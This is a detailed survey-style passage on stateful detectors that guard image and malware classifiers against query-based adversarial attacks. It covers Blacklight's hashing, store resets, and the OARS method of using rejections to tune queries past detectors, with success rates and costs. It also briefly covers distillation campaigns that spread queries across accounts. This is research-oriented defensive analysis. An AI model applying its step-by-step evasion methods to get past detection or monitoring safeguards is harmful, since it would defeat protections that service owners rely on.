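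In a joint advisory that September on Chinese distillation campaigns, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) described similar methods. They report that copiers buy premium subscriptions in bulk, share them among developers, and spread requests over several providers so that none sees the whole campaign. When a provider blocks one route, software switches to another. The same month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (2026) reported an attempt, begun in early July, to extract the hidden reasoning of the company's models.

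A party that can run 20,000 accounts could easily get 21. But these campaigns had the resources of AI companies, and a copied model is worth far more than one misclassified picture. The reports don't establish that accounts are cheap for a lone attacker, although someone who needs only two or three may not care much about the price.

They also describe linking accounts through evidence other than query content, a defence that the 2019 detector lacks. Anthropic traced the campaigns through internet addresses, shared payment methods, synchronised timing and other request data. It also tightened checks on the account types that copiers most often abused, such as education and start-up accounts. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data copiers obtained by about 90% to 99%.

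Researchers have also adapted similarity detection to catch attempts to copy a model. SEAT, a detector by Zhang and colleagues, uses a similarity encoder strengthened by adversarial training. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) explains that SEAT relies on queries used to copy a model resembling each other in ways that ordinary queries do not.

### One store for all users

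With a shared query store, it doesn't matter which account sent a query. But pooling every account's queries in the older detectors would make them too slow. With a million stored queries, Li and colleagues measured 12 seconds per query for the 2019 detector and 3.4 seconds for PRADA, while the classifier itself took 0.05 seconds. Comparing the raw pixels of one ImageNet photograph with those of a million others took 23 minutes. PRADA would also become less accurate, because one more query barely changes the distribution of a million.

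Li and colleagues designed Blacklight to make this search fast. They released it as a preprint in 2020 and published the final version at USENIX Security, a computer security conference, in 2022. For a CIFAR-10 image, it works as follows:

1. Blacklight adds a secret random image, the salt, to the query and sorts each colour value into a bin 50 brightness levels wide.
2. It writes the values out in one long row and slides a window of 20 values along it, one position at a time. This gives 3,053 overlapping windows.
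3. It computes a hash of each window with a one-way function, which turns even slightly different inputs into unrelated numbers and which nobody can feasibly run backwards.
4. It keeps the top 50 hashes in numerical order as the image's fingerprint.
5. It looks up each of the 50 in a table of earlier fingerprints. If any earlier image shares more than 25 of them, Blacklight declares a collision and rejects the query.

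The first step uses the formula

$$Q(x) = \left\lfloor \frac{(x + \text{salt}) \bmod 255}{50} \right\rfloor$$

where *x* is a colour value from 0 to 255. The wide bins hide small changes. Standard NES noise moves a value by about a fifth of a level on average, which gives it a chance of about 0.5% of landing in another bin. About nine in ten windows therefore stay exactly the same, and a noisy copy typically shares more than 40 of the 50 hashes with the original.

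Keeping the top 50 works because the rule selects the same hashes from both images wherever the underlying windows match. An attacker can't predict which windows these will be without knowing the secret values. In the preprint, Li and colleagues proved an upper bound on the chance that two images match if *D* of their *N* = 3,053 hashes differ:

$$\Pr(\text{match}) \le \sum_{k=26}^{50} \frac{\binom{N-D}{k}\binom{D}{50-k}}{\binom{N}{50}}$$

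The right-hand side is the probability that more than 25 of 50 hashes drawn at random from one image also appear in the other. The bound is about one in a thousand if the images share 30% of their hashes, and over 99% if they share 70%. The match rates Li and colleagues measured followed the bound closely.

The same arithmetic weakens the argument that an attacker must send two nearly identical images because the final one has to stay close to the original. An l-infinity budget of 0.05 allows every colour value to move by about 12 levels. If they all moved that far, more than a quarter would change bins, and only about one window in 500 would stay unchanged. The finished adversarial example would then almost certainly not match the original. In practice, Blacklight relies on the near-copies that attackers send during the search. Li and colleagues base their case on these near-copies in the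 2022 version of the paper, and concede there that a future attack without similar queries would escape detection.

The lookup takes about as long with a million stored fingerprints as with a few. On an ordinary desktop processor, Blacklight added 4 to 8 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 query. A million fingerprints take up about 2 GB.

Blacklight rejects queries instead of banning accounts, because a ban would severely punish an ordinary user for one accidental match and a determined attacker would switch accounts. Li and colleagues also considered sending attackers false answers, but this would require more computation and record-keeping.

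PIHA, which Choi, Shin and Choi published in 2023, also uses a shared store and rejects matching queries. Its fingerprint is a perceptual hash, which is meant to be similar for images that people see as similar. According to Feng and colleagues, PIHA smooths the image, converts it to a colour format that separates brightness from colour, and divides it into blocks. It then records each block's local texture by comparing pixels with their neighbours.

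Feng and colleagues ran undisguised attacks against PIHA and Blacklight, ending each run at the first collision. More of the attacks succeeded against PIHA. NES succeeded against it on 14% of ImageNet photographs and 39% of celebrity portraits, using an average of about 9,300 and 7,900 queries respectively, but never succeeded against Blacklight.

### Attackers who keep trying

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight with eight attacks on four image datasets: handwritten digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They used 1,000 starting images per attack, or 500 for ImageNet, and allowed 100,000 queries for each. The attackers kept sending queries after every rejection. None of the attacks succeeded against Blacklight, but they succeeded 89% to 100% of the time on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier.

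Some of these zeros are weak evidence of Blacklight's effectiveness, because even without a defence the label-only version of NES succeeded on just 1% of the handwritten digits and 20% of the ImageNet photographs. For most other combinations of attack and dataset, the success rates with and without Blacklight differed greatly.

Blacklight usually caught an attack within two to eight queries and flagged more than 96% of the attack's queries. The Boundary attack was the exception. It starts from a different picture and approaches the original slowly, so the first detection came after 18 to 42 queries on average. Outside ImageNet, Blacklight flagged only about 64% of the Boundary attack's queries and answered the rest, yet the attack still failed. When Li and colleagues raised the limit to a million queries, the attack succeeded on 96% of CIFAR-10 images without Blacklight and on none with it.

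These attackers were persistent, but they didn't change their search in response to rejections. The test therefore showed that Blacklight stops standard attacks regardless of the number of accounts, but not whether it stops an attacker who chooses each query to avoid rejection.

Query blinding changes the queries without using the detector's replies. In Li and colleagues' blinding tests, Blacklight detected every run that would have succeeded without it, including all 20 runs of NES with shifted images. But a run counted as detected if Blacklight flagged at least one query, and Li and colleagues didn't report how many blinded attacks would still have succeeded after losing the flagged queries. This may help explain why later studies found a few combinations that got through.

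Larger perturbation budgets made detection harder. At four times the usual budget on CIFAR-10, Blacklight detected only 40% of Boundary and HSJA attacks. Lowering the number of shared hashes needed for a match from 25 to 15 raised detection to 95% for Boundary but left it at 40% for HSJA, and the false positive rate rose to 0.74%. An adversarial example changed this much may no longer look much like the original, so this weakness matters mainly when the attacker doesn't also have to fool a person.

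Li and colleagues also tested hypothetical attacks far more efficient than any that existed. They gave the attacker perfect gradients, as if it had the model's weights, and sent each successive image as a query. Blacklight detected every run of one attack that averaged 6.3 queries, but missed 19% of the runs of another that averaged only 3.1.

### Waiting for the store to empty

A shared store receives every customer's queries, so it can't keep them forever. Li and colleagues assume that the service clears it every day or two. The detector then has no record of earlier queries, so an attacker can resume the search where it stopped.

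To estimate how long this would take, they simulated attackers who paused at every rejection and continued after the next reset. The table gives averages over 100 runs of each attack on CIFAR-10, with the waiting time calculated for daily resets.

| Attack | Queries | Resets | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSJA | 1,121 | 1,092 | 3 years |
| Boundary | 6,160 | 2,285 | 6 years |
| NES, scores | 12,695 | 11,471 | 31 years |
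| ECO, scores | 16,591 | 16,590 | 45 years |
| NES, labels only | 67,099 | 65,837 | 180 years |

ECO is another score-based attack, which searches without estimating gradients. With every attack except Boundary, the attacker got little more than one useful answer per day, because the first query after a reset went through but the next one usually resembled it too closely to get through.

The three-year estimate therefore depends mostly on how many queries the attack needs. Li and colleagues required the attack to produce a chosen wrong class, and they didn't include SurFree or Square Attack in this test. When any wrong class was enough, Feng and colleagues' SurFree attack took about 100 queries and their Square Attack fewer than 20, not counting the preliminary test. At one answer per day, SurFree would take about three months and Square Attack less than three weeks.

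The three-year wait is for a single image, but an attacker could work on a thousand images at the same time and finish them all in about three years, because queries based on different images don't normally match each other. The delay protects a service well if the attacker needs a particular image quickly, or if the owner replaces the classifier in the meantime. It gives less protection against an attacker who wants a stock of adversarial examples and can wait.

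The owner can lengthen the wait by clearing the store less often. Storage is a minor obstacle. Fingerprints for 300 million queries a day, the number of images Li and colleagues cite for Facebook's moderation systems, would take up only about 500 GB. But the more fingerprints the store holds, the more likely an ordinary query is to match one by accident. Resets also let the service change its secret values, which makes it harder for an attacker to learn about the detector over time.

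### Attacks designed for Blacklight

An attacker who knows how Blacklight works can try to change at least one value in every window, so that every hash changes. This requires knowing the bin width and the window length. Li and colleagues showed that an attacker could discover both from the detector's rejections if Blacklight didn't use a salt in its first step. The attacker sends pairs of images that differ by a chosen amount, checks whether Blacklight rejects the second one, and narrows down the values by bisection.

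With this information, the attacker arranged the changes to affect as many windows as possible. HSJA then succeeded on 25% of CIFAR-10 images and 20% of ImageNet photographs. When Li and colleagues turned the salt back on, no attack succeeded. The attacker could no longer locate the bin edges and had to make larger changes to be sure of crossing them.

Even when the attacker knew the bin width and window length, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. The altered queries now escaped detection, but the changes distorted the model's answers so much that the search wandered at random. Most query blinding had failed for the same reason.

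The preprint included a less demanding version of this attack. Li and colleagues calculated that avoiding every shared hash would use up the perturbation budget after 23 queries on CIFAR-10. If the attacker allowed as many shared hashes as Blacklight tolerates, the budget would last 533 queries, more than half of the 957 that a typical HSJA attack needed without a defence. They considered the attack impractical because it used up the budget, although only the final image has to stay within it.

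In these experiments, the attacker had to either work out Blacklight's exact settings or change every query as much as the known settings required. OARS, the 2023 attack, needs less information. It uses rejections to find how far apart queries must be to avoid most collisions, then searches with queries about that far apart.

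## 2023: using rejections to tune the next query

OARS stands for Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling. In computer science, an oracle is anything that answers one kind of question without showing how it gets the answer. A detector that rejects matching queries acts as an oracle for the question "is this image too close to one in the store?" The attacker sends an image and receives either a rejection or the model's normal response. Feng and colleagues realised that an attacker can use these responses to find the smallest spacing between queries that mostly avoids collisions, without learning anything else about the detector.

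OARS is a set of changes to existing attacks, and Feng and colleagues applied it to all six standard ones. The attacker doesn't need to know which detector the service uses, or whether it uses one at all. The detector stays on even while the attacker is probing it. Against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, these changes raised the success rates of NES and Square Attack from 0% to more than 90%.

### Rejection sampling

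Rejection sampling is a standard way to draw random values from a distribution that is hard to draw from directly. Suppose a programmer wants random points spread evenly over a disc, but can only generate points spread evenly over a square. The programmer puts the square around the disc, generates points in it and discards those that fall outside the disc. The remaining points cover the disc evenly. The distribution that supplies the candidate points, here the even spread over the square, is called the proposal distribution.

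A badly fitting proposal distribution wastes most draws. A disc fills about 79% of the smallest square that contains it, so a programmer who draws points uniformly from that square discards about one in five. With a square ten times as wide, fewer than one point in a hundred would land on the disc.

In OARS, the attacker wants images as close as possible to the current one without colliding. Because it doesn't know the detector's matching rule, it draws noisy copies from a proposal distribution with an adjustable width, and the detector rejects the ones that collide.

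Each rejected draw uses up a query. If the detector rejects a share *r* of the draws, collecting *n* useful answers takes *n*/(1 − *r*) queries on average. Fifty answers take about 53 queries at a rejection rate of 5%, but 1,000 queries at 95%. OARS therefore has two stages. The adapt stage tunes the width of the proposal distribution so that few draws collide, and the resample stage replaces the draws that still do.

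### The adapt stage

In NES, the proposal distribution is Gaussian noise around the current image, and σ, the strength of the noise, sets its width. The attacker finds a suitable σ by bisection:

1. It takes the midpoint of the current range of σ.
2. It sends a batch of copies of the image with noise of that strength.
3. It calculates the share of the batch that the detector rejected.
4. If this share exceeds a tolerated rate, the noise is too weak, so the attacker keeps the upper half of the range. Otherwise, it keeps the lower half, in case weaker noise also passes.
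5. It repeats this a set number of times and then uses the upper end of the final range.

The method assumes that the average rejection rate falls as σ grows. This is plausible because stronger noise moves the copies further from the original and from each other. On a CIFAR-10 image, ignoring any clipping of colour values, a copy typically lies at an l2 distance of σ × √3072 from the original and about 1.4 times as far from another copy. A detector that compared raw pixels would find fewer matches as σ increased. With a detector that compares hashes or learned codes, the rejection rate may not fall as steadily. If it rose again at higher noise levels, the bisection could discard the half of the range that contained the best value.

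For NES on CIFAR-10, Feng and colleagues searched the range from 0.05 to 0.5 in ten steps of 20 queries, for a total of 200. They set the tolerated rejection rate to zero. The table shows how the first three steps might go with these settings, using invented rejection counts.

| Step | Range before | σ tested | Rejections (invented) | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 to 0.5 | 0.275 | 0 of 20 | 0.05 to 0.275 |
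| 2 | 0.05 to 0.275 | 0.1625 | 11 of 20 | 0.1625 to 0.275 |
| 3 | 0.1625 to 0.275 | 0.21875 | 1 of 20 | 0.21875 to 0.275 |

In the first step nothing collides, so the attacker tries weaker noise. In the second, more than half the queries collide, so the attacker makes the noise stronger again. In the third, a single rejection rules out 0.21875, because the tolerated rate is zero. Seven more steps would narrow the range to a width of about 0.0004.

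This is more precise than batches of 20 can justify. At a noise level where the true rejection rate is 5%, a batch has a 36% chance of containing no rejections, and bisection never returns to a half it has discarded. But the attacker doesn't need the exact value. A σ that is slightly too low causes extra collisions, which the resample stage makes up for, and one that is slightly too high makes the gradient estimate a little less accurate. Five steps would have narrowed the range to 0.014 with half as many queries.

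Against Blacklight, the search would probably differ from this example because every batch should pass, so the search should end at the bottom of its range, at about 0.0504. Noise with σ = 0.05 moves a colour value by about ten brightness levels on average, which puts about a fifth of the values into a different one of Blacklight's 50-level bins. Only about one in a hundred of its 20-value windows would then stay the same, while a match requires more than half of the 50 stored hashes to agree.

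If so, the choice of range did more than the search to avoid collisions in this case. Feng and colleagues chose their ranges from the values that typically worked for the ordinary attacks on undefended models. They report that queries moved further apart when they made Blacklight's matching stricter, so the search does respond to the detector in at least some cases.

### The resample stage

Once the attacker has chosen σ, it estimates the gradient as usual. When the detector rejects a noisy copy, the attacker sends another copy with new noise of the same strength. Resending the rejected copy would be pointless because the detector has already stored it.

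OARS limits the number of retries. For NES on CIFAR-10, the limit is five. If the attacker reaches the limit with too few answers, it averages the ones it has, even if there is only one.

Resampling alone does little for NES, because with the standard σ of 0.001 nearly every copy collides, and so does nearly every replacement. The attacker has to increase σ first.

The attacker that Chen and colleagues simulated in 2019 also redrew images that were too close to its earlier queries, but it had to guess the matching rule. OARS checks images by submitting them to the detector. This uses extra queries, but the answer is always correct for the detector in use.

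### Changing the three operations

Feng and colleagues kept as much of each original attack as they could. When an attack draws random values, such as the noise in NES, OARS keeps the same type of distribution and tunes its width. When an attack uses a fixed quantity, such as a step length, OARS tunes that quantity and treats all the images the operation could produce at that value as the proposal distribution.

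Gradient estimation works as described above for NES. The hard-label attacks HSJA and QEBA draw their noise from the surface of a sphere around the current image, so OARS tunes the sphere's radius. On CIFAR-10, OARS searches radii from 1 to 2 and tolerates a rejection rate of 5%, or one query in a batch of 20.

Each step produces a new image, which can collide with the previous one if the two are too close. Collisions become more likely when an attack shortens its steps as it converges. OARS therefore searches for the shortest step that usually passes. If a step still collides, the attacker tries again in a different gradient direction, up to 20 times for NES on CIFAR-10.

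The settings for that attack fix the step length at 0.1, twice the perturbation budget of 0.05, so it isn't tuned. After clipping, a step of that length puts every colour value at one edge of its permitted range, wherever it was before. The image would then depend only on the latest gradient estimate, and the attack would not improve it gradually. However, Feng and colleagues also describe the NES step as no longer than the budget, in which case the image would keep some of its earlier changes.

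Locating the boundary by bisection causes collisions because each query is closer to an earlier one. If the two starting images are 1 unit apart, the first blend is 1/2 from each of them, the second is 1/4 from the first, and the fifth is 1/32 from its nearest neighbour. If the detector rejects images less than 1/20 apart, the fifth blend collides, so the attacker goes back to the fourth and accepts a less exact location for the boundary. OARS tunes the distance at which the bisection stops, starting from the distance between the current image and the original.

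An ordinary HSJA attack halves the search interval up to eighteen times on a CIFAR-10 image, so stopping after four or five leaves the image much further from the boundary. This matters because a hard-label gradient estimate needs noisy copies on both sides of the boundary. The wider noise that OARS uses to avoid collisions should help by carrying more of the copies across.

The table lists what OARS adjusts in each attack. A dash means that the attack doesn't include that operation.

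| Attack | Estimating a gradient | Taking a step | Locating the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | strength of the noise | step length | – |
| Square | – | number of squares changed at once | – |
| HSJA | radius of the noise | step length | stopping distance |
| QEBA | radius of the noise | step length | stopping distance |
| SurFree | – | size of the move along the arc | stopping distance |
| Boundary | – | length of the sideways move | length of the move towards the original |

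The experiments seem to have used less tuning than this design allows. The published settings include no search ranges for the Boundary attack. For HSJA and QEBA steps on images, they give only a limit of five retries.

The same approach can work for other kinds of input if the attacker can find a single number that controls how different two queries are. For text, Feng and colleagues used edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. They tuned this distance, then added or removed words and spaces until a query was far enough from the original.

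### Why wider spacing makes gradients less accurate

NES estimates how steeply the score changes at the current image by comparing scores on either side of it. If the score is a smooth function *F*, then for one pair of noisy copies

$$\frac{F(x+\sigma\delta)-F(x-\sigma\delta)}{2\sigma} = \delta\cdot\nabla F(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{6}\,D^3F(x)[\delta,\delta,\delta] + \dots$$

The first term on the right is the slope of the score in the direction of the noise pattern δ, which is what the attacker wants. The second is an error that depends on the third derivative of *F* in that direction and grows with the square of σ. Raising σ from the standard 0.001 to 0.05 makes this error 2,500 times as large. Ilyas and colleagues gave an accuracy guarantee for the size of the estimated gradient only as σ approaches zero.

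At σ = 0.05, each noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is about 2.77 from the current image in l2 distance. This is also the farthest the finished adversarial example can be from the original under the l-infinity budget of 0.05. The attacker therefore measures an average slope over a region as wide as the whole area it can search. The average can still show which direction to move, but it misses finer detail.

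Earlier experiments suggested that such attacks would fail because they could not both avoid collisions and get useful gradients. In Chen and colleagues' tests, 0.01 was the highest σ at which NES still succeeded reasonably often. The OARS range for CIFAR-10 starts at 0.05, five times that value. The difference may be partly because the 2019 classifier returned only labels, which carry less information than the scores that OARS-NES uses.

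Li and colleagues also tried spreading queries further apart when they tested Blacklight. They gradually increased NES's learning rate, which they describe as controlling the distance between neighbouring queries, by a factor of more than a thousand. The attack's success rate fell to zero, and Blacklight still detected every run. For HSJA they went up to a factor of a million. Its success rate fell to 15%, and Blacklight again detected every run.

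These results don't contradict those for OARS. A run counted as detected if Blacklight flagged even one query, so any OARS run with at least one rejection would also count as detected, including those that succeeded. Li and colleagues also didn't adjust the spacing in response to rejections or replace the queries that collided.

A defender could try to make collisions unavoidable by matching images that are further apart, which would force the attacker to use even coarser estimates. But this would also flag ordinary queries more often. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived upper limits on detection rates for a general class of feature extractors and analysed how this trade-off affects the convergence of attacks.

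### Square Attack needs only a comparison

Square Attack avoids much of this problem because it doesn't estimate a gradient. The l-infinity version by Andriushchenko and colleagues first adds vertical stripes to the image, each one pixel wide, which move every colour value up or down by the full budget. At each step, the attack picks a random square and sets each colour channel within it to one of the two extremes. It keeps any change that reduces the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes.

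With 10,000 queries available, the attack halves the area of its squares after 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 steps, and four more times after that. A square that covers 5% of a 32-by-32 image is 7 pixels wide and leaves the other 95% of the image unchanged, so a detector can easily match two such images.

OARS-Square therefore changes several squares in one query. It searches for the smallest number of squares that avoids collisions and repeats the search whenever the squares shrink. If a query still collides, the attacker draws another set of squares, up to 300 times per step on CIFAR-10.

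Changing many squares at once makes the search less selective, because the attacker has to accept or discard them together, even if one improves the attack and the others make it worse. But the comparison stays valid however different the two images are, because the attacker only needs to know which has the better score. NES has to convert score differences into a direction, which becomes less reliable as the images become more different.

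### Information for the price of a query

Chen and colleagues had expected attackers to learn little about the 2019 detector, because an attacker loses an account with each ban and learns only about 5.6 bits from it.

A detector that rejects individual queries but leaves the account open gives the attacker up to one bit of information per query. The attacker doesn't have to send 50 images to fill the store before each observation, and sees immediately which query collided. At $1.50 per thousand, the 200 queries in the worked example would cost about 30 cents. If the service had banned an account after each collision, the attacker would have lost 12 accounts to the 12 invented rejections in the first three steps.

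OARS also needs much less information than copying the similarity encoder would. The bisection makes only ten yes-or-no decisions, so it extracts at most ten bits. In principle, two bans could reveal that much, but a practical attack would need more bans because collisions depend partly on chance.

Chen and colleagues suggested delaying bans to hide which query triggered the detector, but this doesn't work for rejections. A service that bans an account a hundred queries late has to answer those hundred queries in the meantime. Blacklight protects the model by withholding answers, so the attacker necessarily notices a rejection.

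Li and colleagues wrote that rejecting queries works only if the detector catches a high proportion of an attack's queries, as Blacklight did with most standard attacks. OARS uses the rejections to lower that proportion until the attack gets enough answers.

The service could hide its rejections by returning random labels or noisy scores for queries that collide. Feng and colleagues thought this could make OARS harder to carry out, but that an attacker might still recognise the false answers by studying their distribution. Random labels could also let an attacker get an unaltered image misclassified by sending it twice, because the second copy collides and may receive a wrong label.

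### What rejections reveal about other users

With a shared query store, a rejection can also reveal what other customers have sent. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes how an attacker can check whether someone has submitted a particular image to a service protected by Blacklight. The attacker submits the same image, and if the detector rejects it, the store probably already contains that image or a very similar one.

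The researchers tested this with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that stood in for other customers' queries and 1,000 that nobody had submitted. Blacklight rejected all of the first group and none of the second, so the attacker correctly identified which images had been submitted. The attacker could be wrong if an unrelated image happened to match an earlier query, but this is rare when the detector has a low false positive rate.

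The attacker must already have the image, or a close copy, so this method can confirm a guess but can't recover an unknown one. It also detects only images sent since the service last cleared its store. The attacker's own query goes into the store, so repeating the test would produce a rejection whether or not another customer had sent the image.

A separate store for each account would prevent this leak but would again let attackers spread their queries over many accounts. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* points out that detectors of model copying face the same choice. At the time, these detectors all kept users' histories separate, which left them open to attackers with several accounts.

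## 2023: how often the attack succeeded and what it cost

Feng and colleagues tested OARS against the 2019 detector, Blacklight, PIHA and IIoT-SDA, which protects a malware classifier. The inputs were CIFAR-10 images, ImageNet photographs, celebrity portraits from CelebA-HQ, and malware samples. For each combination, they attacked 100 inputs with a limit of 100,000 queries per input. NES, HSJA and QEBA had to make the model output a chosen wrong class, while any wrong class counted for Square, SurFree and Boundary.

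Ordinary attacks spread over 2 to 21 accounts had already beaten the 2019 detector on 98% to 100% of CIFAR-10 images, so the shared-store detectors were a better test of the new attack.

### Success rates on images

The table shows results against Blacklight on CIFAR-10. Feng and colleagues first tested 100 images, then repeated the test with 1,000 because 100 is a small sample. The query counts are averages over the successful attacks in the larger test.

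| Attack | Standard | Blinding | OARS, 100 images | OARS, 1,000 images | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 0% | 4% or less | 99% | 96% | 1,585 |
| Square | 0% | 33% | 93% | 93% | 206 |
| HSJA | 0% | 4% or less | 82% | 86% | 1,573 |
| QEBA | 0% | 4% or less | 98% | 97% | 1,324 |
| SurFree | 0% | 4% or less | 81% | 83% | 149 |
| Boundary | 0% | 4% or less | 98% | 99% | 2,819 |

The two OARS columns never differ by more than four points, about what chance would produce with 100 images. In the smaller test, NES took 1,540 queries on average.

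The paper gives two success rates for QEBA against Blacklight's default settings, 98% in the main results and 86% in a table comparing different settings. The larger test found 97%, so the higher figure is probably right.

OARS also worked on larger images and against PIHA, but less evenly:

| Attack | Blacklight, ImageNet | Blacklight, portraits | PIHA, CIFAR-10 | PIHA, ImageNet | PIHA, portraits |
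|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 100% | 100% | 83% | 92% | 97% |
| Square | 84% | 96% | 99% | 87% | 100% |
| HSJA | 50% | 77% | 76% | 91% | 90% |
| QEBA | 50% | 93% | 95% | 96% | 100% |
| SurFree | 93% | 98% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Boundary | 38% | 73% | 90% | 46% | 70% |

NES succeeded against Blacklight on every ImageNet photograph, using an average of 10,551 queries. The lowest success rates were also on ImageNet, where HSJA and QEBA each reached 50% against Blacklight, and Boundary reached 38%.

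How much these weak results help a defender depends on what the attacker can see and needs to achieve. Boundary's 38% matters little, because an attacker who sees only labels and will accept any wrong class can use SurFree, which reached 93%. An attacker who sees scores and needs a chosen class can use NES. But only two of the six attacks, HSJA and QEBA, suit an attacker who sees only labels and needs a chosen class. Each failed half the time against Blacklight on ImageNet, so Blacklight still gave substantial protection in that case.

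### Malware

In *IIoT Deep Malware Threat Hunting*, Esmaeili, Azmoodeh and colleagues (2022) presented IIoT-SDA, a detector for networked industrial devices, and reported that it detected 93.1% of a wide range of adversarial examples. According to Feng and colleagues, it arranges a program's byte code as a matrix, compresses the matrix with a neural network, and compares the result with its 11 nearest neighbours from the same account. It keeps separate stores, as the 2019 detector does, and rejects queries, as Blacklight does.

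Feng and colleagues report that the best OARS attack succeeded almost 100% of the time against each of the four detectors, including this one. In the malware attacks, OARS-HSJA tried noise radii from 0.001 to 20 in twenty steps of 20 queries each, for a total of 400 queries, twice as many as on CIFAR-10.

This result is harder to interpret than the image results because a program with altered bytes may not run, whereas an image with slightly altered colours is still usable. Feng and colleagues define success as a wrong answer within the perturbation budget, whether or not the altered program works.

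### Repeats by other researchers

*Query Provenance Analysis* lists OARS results for Blacklight and PIHA on the same three image collections. All 36 figures are identical to those of Feng and colleagues, so they can't count as independent confirmation. The paper adds a new test on handwritten digits, with twice the usual perturbation budget. The table compares success rates against Blacklight with those of the standard attacks on an undefended classifier.

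| Attack on handwritten digits | Standard, no detector | OARS against Blacklight |
|---|---|---|
| NES | 40% | 2% |
| Square | 98% | 55% |
| HSJA | 82% | 76% |
| QEBA | 98% | 87% |
| SurFree | 74% | 71% |
| Boundary | 73% | 69% |

The hard-label attacks' success rates fell only slightly, but Square's fell by nearly half and NES almost stopped working. NES had been one of the strongest attacks on CIFAR-10, so an attacker can't assume that the best attack on one kind of image will be the best on another.

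*AdvQDet* reports a separate run of OARS. On CIFAR-10, the six attacks succeeded against Blacklight on 92% to 100% of images, slightly more than Feng and colleagues had found. On ImageNet, the rates ranged from 37% for Boundary, again the weakest attack, to 93% for HSJA. QEBA succeeded on 73%. Feng and colleagues had found 50% for both HSJA and QEBA.

Part of that gap may come from an easier task. Without a detector, OARS-HSJA in this study needed only about 1,900 queries per ImageNet photograph, whereas *Query Provenance Analysis* measured 13,237 for standard HSJA when the attack had to produce a chosen class. If the *AdvQDet* runs counted any wrong class as a success, the 93% doesn't contradict the 50%. NES, however, did worse against PIHA than in the original study, succeeding on 55% of ImageNet photographs compared with 92%.

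In a small 2026 re-test of OARS by Lee and colleagues, HSJA and Boundary never succeeded against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, but they succeeded 35% and 55% of the time, respectively, on ImageNet. Together, the studies support the claim that OARS can defeat Blacklight and PIHA, but each attack's success rate depends heavily on the implementation and settings.

### What tuning and resampling each contribute

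Resampling does little for NES without tuning. In an earlier version of their paper, where the tuned attack is called NESRadial, Feng and colleagues ran a test that bears on whether stronger noise from the start could replace the tuning. They set Blacklight to match images more readily than usual, ran NES with three fixed noise strengths, and kept the best result. They then ran the tuned attack on the images on which NES had failed. The table shows how often the classifier was still right.

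| Images | No attack | After fixed noise | After tuned noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.6% | 66.2% | 10.0% |
| ImageNet | 78.1% | 31.0% | 8% |

Fixed noise succeeded on about 28% of the CIFAR-10 images that the model had originally classified correctly, and about 60% of the ImageNet ones. After the tuned attack, the figure rose to about 90% for both. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of tuning, because the tuned attack was also a second attempt at each surviving image. Guessing a noise strength is still enough to evade the detector on some images, and tuning appears to add many more.

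On CIFAR-10, 32.3% of the tuned attack's queries collided, compared with 5.3% for fixed noise. Tuning causes some of the extra collisions, because the search has to try noise that is too weak in order to find where collisions begin.

The Boundary attack results show why an attacker also needs a way to continue after a rejection. In the same experiment, the standard version barely affected the CIFAR-10 classifier, which still classified 91.0% of images correctly. The modified version lengthened its sideways moves after a rejection. If the detector rejected the move back towards the original image, the attack skipped it and continued from its best earlier image. This version reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0.0% even though Blacklight rejected 43.6% of its queries.

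Once the noise gives its queries the right spacing, NES has few rejected queries to replace. *Query Provenance Analysis* traced one OARS-NES attack on an ImageNet photograph that succeeded against Blacklight after 3,075 queries. Blacklight accepted 97.4% of them and rejected about 80. The attack took 2,839 queries against PIHA, which accepted 98.66% of them.

### The price of a successful attack

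Feng and colleagues argue that evading a detector costs little. They note that image-classification services typically charge $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries and that most OARS attacks finished in fewer than 10,000. NES on CIFAR-10 needed about 900 queries without a detector and about 1,500 with Blacklight, which adds less than a dollar. The largest increase they report is about $18, for HSJA on ImageNet.

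The attacker also has a small one-time cost for choosing the ranges that OARS searches. This took Feng and colleagues about 1,000 queries and less than 15 minutes for each combination of attack and image collection. At $1.50 per thousand queries, that adds about $1.50.

But these averages leave out failed attempts. If *Q* is the average number of queries in a successful run, *p* is the success rate and *L* is the number of queries in a failed run, then

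$$\text{queries per success} = Q + \frac{1-p}{p}\,L$$

The fraction is the average number of failures per success. A pessimistic estimate sets *L* to the full 100,000 queries.

For HSJA on ImageNet, *p* is 0.5, so each success comes with one failure on average. *Query Provenance Analysis* measured 13,237 queries for HSJA without a detector. An extra $18 buys another 12,000 queries at $1.50 per thousand, so a successful run takes roughly 25,200. Adding 100,000 queries for the failed run gives a total of about 125,200, or $188. The table applies the same calculation to other attacks on Blacklight. These prices are calculated, not measured.

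| Attack | Success rate | Queries, successes only | Queries with failures | Price with failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, CIFAR-10 | 99% | 1,540 | 2,550 | $3.83 |
| NES, ImageNet | 100% | 10,551 | 10,551 | $15.83 |
| SurFree, CIFAR-10 | 81% | 145 | 23,602 | $35.40 |
| HSJA, ImageNet | 50% | about 25,200 | about 125,200 | about $188 |

In *Query Provenance Analysis*, HSJA succeeded on every ImageNet photograph when there was no detector, at about $20 each. On the pessimistic assumption, Blacklight therefore raises the cost of a success more than ninefold, adding about $168 instead of $18. Many attackers could still afford this. If the success rate were 93%, as in *AdvQDet*, and the successful runs took equally long, the cost of a success would fall to about $49.

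The pessimistic assumption can also greatly overstate the cost. Failed runs may end early if the attack can't find any query that passes, and an attacker can give up sooner. SurFree's successful runs on CIFAR-10 took 145 queries on average, so at most 14.5% of them took more than 1,000. With a limit of 1,000 queries, SurFree would still succeed on at least 69% of images. Including failed runs, each success would then take at most about 590 queries on average, or 89 cents.

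These average costs per success apply to an attacker who wants some number of adversarial examples and doesn't mind which images they come from. They are of little use to someone who needs one particular image, because the attack may keep failing on it. None of these studies reports how often a random restart (another run on the same image with a new random seed) turns a failure into a success.

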